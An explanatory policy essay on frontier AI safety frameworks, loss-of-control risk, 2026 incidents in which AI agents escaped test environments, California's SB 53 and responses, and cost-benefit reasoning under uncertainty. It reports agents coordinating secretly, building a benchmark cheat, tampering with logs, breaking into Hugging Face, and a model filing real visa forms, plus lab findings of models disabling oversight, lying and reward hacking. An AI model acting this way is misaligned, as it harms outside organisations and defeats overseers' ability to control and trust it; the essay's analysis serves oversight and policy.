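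The harder decisions now concern the higher threshold, which Anthropic redefined in May 2026 to match the threat more closely. An uplift trial is much less practical at this threshold. If only a few hundred of the specialists a model might replace exist worldwide, researchers could not recruit 153 of them, and a task realistic enough to test the ability might itself be dangerous. Developers will probably have to rely on the judgement of a few experts. Readers of a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests and safeguards, will have little independent evidence to check that judgement against.

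### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The Knight First Amendment Institute's objection to self-assessment also applies here, because each company defines its own threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 revision, welcomes the new tracked levels and stronger security but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an internal group at OpenAI assesses whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations.

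Vague wording leaves more room for this internal judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from 2025, notes that the High threshold does not say whether a model must enable 0.01 per cent of novices (one in 10,000) or all of them. The post also finds it very unclear how much assurance the safeguards must provide. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk, but a company can still claim to meet a stronger requirement if outsiders cannot tell when it has failed.

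Developers can fairly reply that no public body has offered a more exact threshold. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their models and whether those arguments are good enough. For now, its chief executive and responsible scaling officer make the final decision. A biological finding alone does not trigger outside review of a risk report. Anthropic requires that review only if the trust that oversees the company asks for it, or if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and omits information an outside researcher would need.

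### Commitments that depend on competitors

Companies can also rewrite their commitments. In spring 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

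The effect is clearest for new weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could defeat the safeguards or steal the weights. It thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale devised by RAND, a research organisation. In its own plan, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its present ones, over a wider range of uses, but does not promise that level of security. It also promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, but only for models that can automate AI research.

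Anthropic argues that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. This is a real problem, but the argument also suits a company that wants to keep releasing models. The revised policy is probably a more accurate forecast of what Anthropic would do under pressure, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

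The other two developers have similar exceptions. Google may consider whether another company's public model has the same abilities and weaker safeguards, in which case its own release adds less risk. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

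Each exception is reasonable if only one company uses it. But if all three have one, a single careless release could justify weaker safeguards at every company, even though each had measured its models against a fixed baseline. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, and by requiring its board and oversight trust to approve any risk report that depends heavily on comparison with competitors.

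### Open-weight models

As with voice cloning, an attacker can avoid a developer's classifiers and account checks by using an open-weight model. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center examined this problem in a "pre-mortem" of AI-enabled terrorism, imagining that a disaster had happened and working out how it came about. They looked at attacks that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author, predicts in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that such an attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

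Casper thinks developers can make a closed model very secure, though not perfectly, by combining filtered training data, trained refusals, monitoring and user checks. Open-weight models are much harder to protect. He estimates that removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most. He also says that a search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, turns up about 15,000 models that people have altered to answer harmful requests.

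He also estimates that open models are about six months behind the best closed ones. If this holds for biology, safeguards on a closed model delay access to a dangerous ability by about six months. That could be enough time for governments to tighten controls on materials or improve outbreak detection, but the protection is temporary. Developers of open models could filter dangerous material out of the training data, though this would make the models somewhat less useful for legitimate biology.

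The biological part of this forecast is the least certain. Casper notes that there is less open research on biological and chemical terrorism than on cyberattacks, and that no major incident has occurred. He cites an attack in India in which people consulted models about making poisons. This shows intent and some capability, but not how much the models helped. His view that credible risks may be months or a year or two away is expert judgement, and the exercise describes how an attack could happen without measuring how likely one is.

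### A poor fit with established risk management

In older safety-critical industries, regulators usually start by deciding how much risk to accept. Aviation authorities, for example, expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and engineers use that figure to work out how reliable each part must be. The AI frameworks start with what a model can do, and do not state how many deaths, at what probability, would be too many. Since risk depends on likelihood as well as ability, a model just below a threshold could pose more risk with a hundred million users and weak safeguards than a model above it used by ten vetted laboratories.

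Developers could answer that they have no data on failures, whereas aviation has decades of it. A company that announced a limit of one death a year could not show that it had met the limit. It can at least test what its models are able to do, though Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis.

Safety cases bring the frameworks closer to established practice, since operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs also write them. But those operators submit theirs to a regulator that can refuse permission, while at Google an internal body decides. Even without perfect data, developers could adopt more of the established practice by publishing a range for the probability of harm, the assumptions behind it and the point at which they would stop.

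Another criticism is that the frameworks prepare for the wrong attacks. The Center for Security Policy Studies' *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Facilitating Access to Biological Threats* (2025) cites the Global Terrorism Database, which records 209,706 attacks over 50 years, of which 36, or about one in 5,800, involved biological weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes AI's likely effect on terrorism as "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses.

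Breaking Defense (2026) argues that attention to weapons of mass destruction is understandable, but that people have already used AI to help with conventional attacks. Police described the Las Vegas car bombing of January 2025 as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. A study found that the Nigerian extremist group Boko Haram was using AI to plan attacks. A Canadian school shooter allegedly consulted ChatGPT in February 2026.

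The low historical rate comes from a period when few attackers had the necessary skill. AI might remove that obstacle, so the rate is less reassuring than it looks. It is still some evidence that most terrorists prefer simpler weapons, and a better model may not change that preference. The criticism is stronger for conventional attacks. A bombing that kills a few people falls far below every threshold in the table, so a developer could follow its framework fully and do nothing about such attacks. Anthropic addresses harms outside its framework through its usage policy and other work, where account monitoring can draw on actual cases.

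## Preparing for loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, while others consider it implausible. Bengio and colleagues reviewed research up to December 2025, and nobody had documented a case by then. In 2026, AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers, which gave regulators real events to debate.

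### The evidence at the end of 2025

According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control can occur only if an AI system is able to undermine human control, it tends to use that ability, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity.

Researchers found that AI systems were well short of the ability needed for a loss of control. Agents consistently failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to obstacles. They also could not reliably complete the steps needed to copy themselves to new computers, such as passing an identity check to rent cloud servers. But the length of the tasks agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so this finding was likely to go out of date.

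The evidence on tendency came mostly from laboratories. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Models had also become better at recognising tests and at reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a model might alter the program that checks its code instead of fixing the code. Both skills make tests less reliable, because a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until people are using the model.

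Bengio and colleagues concluded that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to tell whether early signs would develop into actual loss of control.

Guidance at that point was mostly that developers should watch for such signs. The EU's Code of Practice required signatories to its safety chapter to assess loss of control, and the large developers tested for related abilities under their own policies. Bengio and colleagues also described technical measures still in development. Developers could monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, use some AI systems to oversee others, and argue in a safety case that a model is unlikely to subvert its controls. Deployers could limit a system's access and permissions, since an agent that can rent servers has opportunities to evade control that a customer-service chatbot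 lacks.

Nobody had agreed on what level of ability or tendency should make such measures mandatory. In July 2026, agents attacked another company during a test, though much of the advice treated testing as the safe stage, in which a developer learns what a model can do before exposing anyone to it.

### The July breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents find and exploit software weaknesses. The company had reduced the models' safeguards because it believed the test environment was isolated. On 16 July the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI later announced that its own agents were responsible.

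OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from the nonprofit Redwood Research, working under contract to METR. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs.

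*Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, from the Greek news site Newsbeast, reports that the board began when one agent left a message asking for help and others found it. One agent became the coordinator, although nobody had programmed it to. It also reports that 688 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their test, but nearly all of them joined in anyway.

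The intrusion did little damage. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July. The company found that the intruder had accessed no customer content except five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to hacking benchmarks.

The investigators found that part of the cause was OpenAI's mistake in giving the communicating agents a task they could not complete legitimately. Accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face, though in each they were trying to beat the test. Hugging Face's investigators believed the agent was looking for the benchmark's solutions, whereas Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes the attack as part of the agents' research into how to exploit the scoring system.

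The investigation left larger questions unanswered, partly because OpenAI set its terms. The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI limited their investigation to the week of the attack, although agents had been breaking into other systems for two months without anyone realising. OpenAI's own report covers those two months in less depth.

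The researchers also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to analyze it. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. The researchers did not notice the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

The breach did not meet the definition of loss of control, because people stopped the agents and regained control. But it weakened the reassurance from 2025. Agents that supposedly lost track of longer tasks had kept up a joint project for days, perhaps because the message board preserved what each had learned. They had also undermined real controls outside a laboratory demonstration. OpenAI had provided the third condition, opportunity, by reducing the safeguards and leaving a way out of the test environment.

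### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic also announced in July that its Claude models had broken out of test environments and into three outside organisations, as Engadget reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case, which Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

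In June an OpenAI agent gained access to data from the government agency Services Australia and three other systems. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian, reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in mid-September. The prime minister called the privacy consequences minor.

According to a lawsuit that California filed in November, another OpenAI agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, after the company had strengthened its security, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two hours until people intervened. The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents and had made only 27 public. No court has tested these claims, and most of the 80 incidents may not have been successful attacks.

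### Why SB 53 did not cover the breach

California already had a law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains that it covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's default threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must address models used only internally.

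All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The public may never see these reports, because the law exempts them from California's public-records act.

The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model must do this in one of three ways:

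- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as theft or murder if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The July breach matched the second and third but fell far short of the required scale. California officials said it did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

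The statute's definition of a critical safety incident largely explains why. Three of its four parts require actual harm: death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, death or injury from a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The agents injured nobody, so none of these applied.

The fourth part, which does not require an injury, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs seem close to this. But the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The first condition is probably met, because ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception. The second depends on what can be inferred from the breach about future models, which experts disagree about.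 The state's conclusion is therefore a defensible reading of the law, but others are possible.

### Harms between ordinary law and catastrophe law

SB 53 sets its thresholds high because it is meant for disasters, and it applies them to each incident separately. A developer could therefore have 20 separate breaches in a year, each causing $50 million in damage and no injuries, for a total of $1 billion, without one catastrophic incident under the law.

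Other laws do not fill the gap well. Computer-crime laws generally punish people who intentionally break into a system, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended this. Data-breach laws usually require a company to notify people when an intruder obtains their personal information, but the five datasets apparently contained test material. Australia's government also said the available evidence did not suggest that its citizens' personal data had been taken. Victims can sue for their losses, but the losses in these cases were small compared with the harm the incidents suggest later models might cause.

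The gap also made the law less effective at its main purpose. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks so that legislators can make better rules later. The July breach was probably the most informative event of the law's first year, and developers had no clear duty to report it.

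Europe did somewhat better. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, but that EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The public learned about the recent incidents from companies, independent researchers and government evaluators, not through any reporting law.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has tried to apply ordinary law anyway, suing OpenAI on 16 November and arguing that it ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. The state also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, and it wants a court to order changes to the company's practices and impose penalties of $2,500 per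 violation on each of two defendants. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. A court might count violations differently, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter far more than the fine.

### California's proposals

Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down, and clarified developers' legal liability. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, now says signing only the narrower one was a mistake. On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to reconsider several of these ideas, as CalMatters reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He asked for recommendations by 16 November, including on how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

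The agencies responded with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI alignment. The Governor of California's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), says that the state should set baseline safety standards, not the companies.

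Independent organisations would check whether developers meet those standards during training, development and deployment. A law that provides for such organisations was enacted on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and Newsom has told agencies to speed up work on it. The report goes further and proposes that the state license them. It also suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies, because auditors who depend on a company for future work have a reason to be lenient. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, a METR employee told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

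The report proposes widening the range of incidents that developers must report and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. This would close much of the gap that the July breach exposed, but faster reporting helps only if developers also monitor their agents well. In the Australian case, OpenAI took at least two weeks to notify the government after it learned of the incident. A 48-hour deadline would have removed most of that delay, but it would not have shortened the time between June and August, when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done.

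The most controversial proposal is an emergency power to shut models down. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says that officials could use it when they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control. A shutdown order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed.

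This power would have been little use in July, because officials cannot order a halt to something nobody has noticed. If the state's account of 20 September is right, OpenAI noticed quickly but had no automatic stop. The report also proposes requiring developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, which seems more useful in such cases. The state's power to order a halt is better suited to a developer that knows of a danger and refuses to act. It would be much weaker against an open-weight model, since officials could not recall copies already downloaded.

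The report also calls for authority to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The case for a limit is based on a forecast that people would have even less chance to notice problems if AI systems did most of the development. The 2026 incidents provide little direct evidence about this danger.

None of these recommendations had become law by the end of November. Legislators could propose new bills from 7 December, and any that pass will probably go to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra. OpenAI has asked for a narrower change to SB 53. It wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the visa applications, because Anthropic's model submitted a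 form on a public website.

Other governments have started similar work. Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including one to consider mandatory incident reports, and plans a new AI safety regulator. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous systems among the gaps in UK rules. A White House task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents, and it put an official in charge of designing the process. The detailed federal practices remain voluntary. Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (30 November 2026) that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

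### Early loss of control or ordinary failure?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, sees the July breach as early evidence of loss of control. Writing only for herself in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. Mother Jones quotes her as writing that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is an impression, since there is no scale for measuring that distance, but she had studied the agents' messages.

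Her reading explains well how the agents behaved towards one another and towards OpenAI. They coordinated without instructions, tried to hide what they were doing, and mostly carried on after recognising that the attack was out of bounds. One agent wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then attempted an experiment that would make it fail its own test. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do that. OpenAI also found agents cheating on tests unrelated to hacking, including one involving a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the behaviour of AI agents, told reporters that this suggests the problem may have deeper causes than one badly designed test.

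Bonta blames OpenAI for failing to take precautions. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as dismissing "science fiction fantasies" and blaming a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. This explains well how the agents got the chance to attack. OpenAI gave them an impossible task, reduced their safeguards, left a way out and missed the signs. The visa applications also look fairly ordinary, because the model was trying to finish its assigned task after the practice form failed to load. A careful engineer would block a test agent's access to the live site regardless of her views on the long-term danger of AI.

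Each side also benefits from its own explanation, though that does not show that either explanation is wrong. Bonta's case is stronger if the breach was foreseeable and preventable. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, which makes the breach look less like OpenAI's fault.

The explanations are also compatible. An incident may require both an engineering failure and a model's tendency to get around controls, so an investigator who finds one still has reason to look for the other. The disagreement is about what will happen as models improve. If the incidents were mainly engineering failures, giving models solvable tasks and isolating them better should make such incidents rare. But better isolation will help only until models can defeat it if they have acquired a lasting tendency to get around controls.

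METR has proposed investigations that could help settle this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether agents took active steps to deceive people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators could rerun the test with solvable tasks and a harmless copy of the attack target. The results would favour the engineering explanation if the agents stopped cheating, and Cotra's if they kept attacking the copy or resisted an instruction to stop. These results would need careful interpretation because models have become better at recognising tests.

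Counting attempts as well as escapes would help too. Suppose a laboratory runs 100,000 tests a month, agents try to escape in one test in 1,000, and isolation fails to stop one attempt in 50. That gives 100 attempts and two escapes a month. Making isolation ten times more effective would cut escapes to one every five months. If the next model's agents tried ten times as often, escapes would return to two a month, and someone who counted only escapes would see no change. Real escapes could be less regular, because the July agents shared what they learned, so one success could quickly lead to hundreds.

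The lawsuit's figure of 80 incidents cannot show such a trend without the number of runs and attempts. California could ask for both numbers when it widens its reporting rules. If it requires reports only of escapes, it will miss the attempts that isolation stopped, which are the best evidence of whether the models' own behaviour is getting worse.

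## How much evidence should be required before acting

California's legislators will have to vote on the state's proposals before anyone knows whether the 2026 incidents were early signs of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of choice the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

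### The case for acting early

People who favour early action usually rely on three premises: the harm could be very large or irreversible, the evidence may arrive too late for anyone to prepare, and early measures are affordable and easy to undo.

The first premise would justify almost any precaution, because anyone can imagine a large enough catastrophe. Supporters can reply by describing the steps that lead to the harm, as developers do in their threat models, so that researchers can test each step. This works fairly well for biological weapons, because specialists know what an attacker would need, but less well for loss of control, because experts disagree about what the steps would be.

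*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 on its tenth launch, and argues that nine successful missions had helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Laws also take years to have any effect. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, but the duties for hiring tools do not start until December 2027. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can manage keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow 64-fold during a delay of three and a half years.

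Critics answer that smaller failures usually come first and give people time to react. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They imagine a robot asked to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, people would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted such a system with consequential decisions.

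Early failures help only if outsiders learn about them. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Casper and colleagues note that the company never published a report on the incidents. The July 2026 breach became public and served as a warning. A deadly pathogen might give no warning, so the premise about timing is stronger for biological weapons than for AI agents that misbehave often and on a small scale.

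Some early measures are cheaper and easier to undo than others. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it might help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It took court rulings and executive action to remove the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. A licensing system for AI models could be just as hard to remove. A duty to report incidents is much easier to repeal, and even an ambitious law can be undone, as when Colorado replaced its whole AI Act before it took effect.

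### The case for waiting

People who want more evidence before acting argue that nobody knows the risks well enough to justify costly rules. Casper and colleagues collect several examples. In a 2024 letter opposing the California bill that Newsom vetoed, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted lawmakers to keep existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

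Researchers can estimate the marginal risk of current models, as they did in the uplift trial. But any figure for a model that nobody has built is a forecast, so a legislature that insisted on measured marginal risk could never act before a model was built.

Opponents of regulation make similar demands for evidence of existing harms. Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford research centre, said there had been no "massive evidence" of AI discrimination. This demand is easier to meet, because employers' records can show how a hiring tool treats different groups. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on the harms of present systems, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

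Another reason to wait is that early rules may target the wrong problems. For example, officials concluded that SB 53's reporting rules did not cover the July breach. But the gap became obvious within a year of the governor signing the bill, and legislators now have a law they can amend.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their later essay, they add that limits on what companies can release burden those who build a tool, not the criminals who misuse it. But the people who would die in an attack have not agreed to the risk either, so inaction needs a justification too. The point about tools is also weak when a developer's own agents break into another company, because the developer is then much more directly responsible.

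Waiting leads to better rules only if evidence accumulates. AI companies hold much of that evidence, and Casper and colleagues point out that companies have a reason not to write down the dangers they discover, since a plaintiff can use the documents in court. A government that waits without requiring anything of companies may know little more in three years than it does now.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

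A measure that costs C a year pays for itself when p × r × L is greater than C, where p is the yearly chance of a loss L and r is the fraction by which the measure cuts that chance. To use invented numbers, suppose that safeguards cost $100 million a year and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The safeguards pay for themselves if the chance of the disaster without them is above $100 million ÷ (0.5 × $100 billion), or 0.2 per cent a year, which is an average of once in 500 years.

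A bank considering a delay on suspicious transfers has an easier problem. Say its customers lose $20 million to scams every year. The bank already expects the losses and only has to estimate how much the delay would reduce them. If the delay costs $3 million a year, it has to cut losses by more than 15 per cent to be worthwhile. The bank can try it on a random half of its customers and find out within a year. If their losses fall by 25 per cent, a delay for everyone would save $5 million a year, and the bank should introduce it.

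Nobody can run such a trial for the disaster, and the answer depends heavily on p. The table shows how the answer changes when p is ten times lower or higher than the break-even value. The last column gives the chance that ten years would pass without the disaster if the safeguards were not in place.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected loss avoided per year | Net result after the $100 million cost | Chance of no disaster in ten years |
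|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $10 million | $90 million worse off | 99.8% |
| 0.2% | $100 million | Break-even | 98.0% |
| 2% | $1 billion | $900 million better off | 81.7% |

Ten years without a disaster are likely in every row of the table, so a government would learn very little from them about which row applies. To rule out a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of disaster with 95 per cent confidence, it would need about 1,500 years without one, and AI systems would have to stay the same throughout.

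The value of r is uncertain too. The bank can measure it, but an AI developer can only estimate how often its classifiers would stop a real attacker. If most attackers could switch to an open-weight model, r might be 5 per cent instead of 50, and the break-even chance would rise from 0.2 to 2 per cent a year. So people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether the classifiers are worth using.

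Irreversible harm lowers the break-even chance of failure because the losses continue. Suppose a failure costs society $5 billion a year. If the damage can be repaired in two years, the total loss is $10 billion, and the safeguards pay only if the chance of failure is above 2 per cent. If the damage is permanent, the loss over 40 years is $200 billion, and the break-even chance falls to 0.1 per cent.

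A government has reason to delay a measure it cannot reverse. Suppose a new type of model has a one in ten chance of being dangerous, and research will show in two years whether it is. If it is dangerous, it brings a 2 per cent yearly chance of the $100 billion disaster; otherwise it is harmless. The average chance is 0.2 per cent a year, exactly the break-even point. If the government has to commit to the safeguards for ten years, it spends $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion, so it gains nothing.

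If the government can cancel the safeguards after two years, it expects to break even until then and keeps paying afterwards only if the model is dangerous. It then has a one in ten chance of a net benefit of $900 million a year for eight years, so the expected gain is $720 million. Economists call the gain from being able to change course option value. Waiting two years and then acting on the research would produce the same expected gain here. Starting at once with safeguards that can be cancelled would be better if the chance of danger were higher than one in ten, and waiting would be better if it were lower.

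### Expert judgement in place of frequency data

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude, because there are no similar past events or precise models to base them on. By contrast, an insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds of a hand from the rules. Fry similarly argues that some AI technologies pose deep uncertainties rather than risks, because nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of a bad outcome.

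Researchers can study a risk even without data on how often it occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true value may be zero and further research could show this. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend, in the same category. The comparison is a good argument for research but a weaker one for delaying action, because astronomers could measure the asteroid's path years in advance, whereas developers keep changing the AI systems that researchers are trying to assess.

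In the meantime, governments can ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 people from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025.

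The survey covered 24 risks from a list compiled from 74 earlier frameworks. Participants rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Examples of the top level, catastrophic, were more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

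On average, participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments continued as before. The highest figures were 21.5 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. False information, a harm that already exists, received 12.8 per cent. A 10 per cent chance over five years is about 2 per cent a year, ten times the break-even point in the earlier example.

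Participants also thought precautions would help. When they assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts by organisations and governments, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to about 12 per cent. If the loss is $100 billion, a fall of 9.5 percentage points over five years is worth $9.5 billion, or $1.9 billion a year. But Saeri and colleagues did not examine what these efforts would cost, and they deliberately described them only briefly, so participants may have imagined very different policies.

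There are good reasons not to use these figures directly in the calculation. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies. Only 20 per cent of the 826 people the researchers invited, directly or through colleagues, completed the survey, and those who volunteered may be more worried about AI risk than other experts. Specialists also often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do.

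The definition of catastrophe is also broad. A participant could give a high figure because she expects large financial losses, and a reader could take it as a forecast of mass death. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already caused more damage than that every year.

The figures do not give an overall forecast either, because the categories overlap and nobody asked the participants for a combined probability. For example, an AI model that helps someone make a pathogen could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent, but only if the risks were independent.

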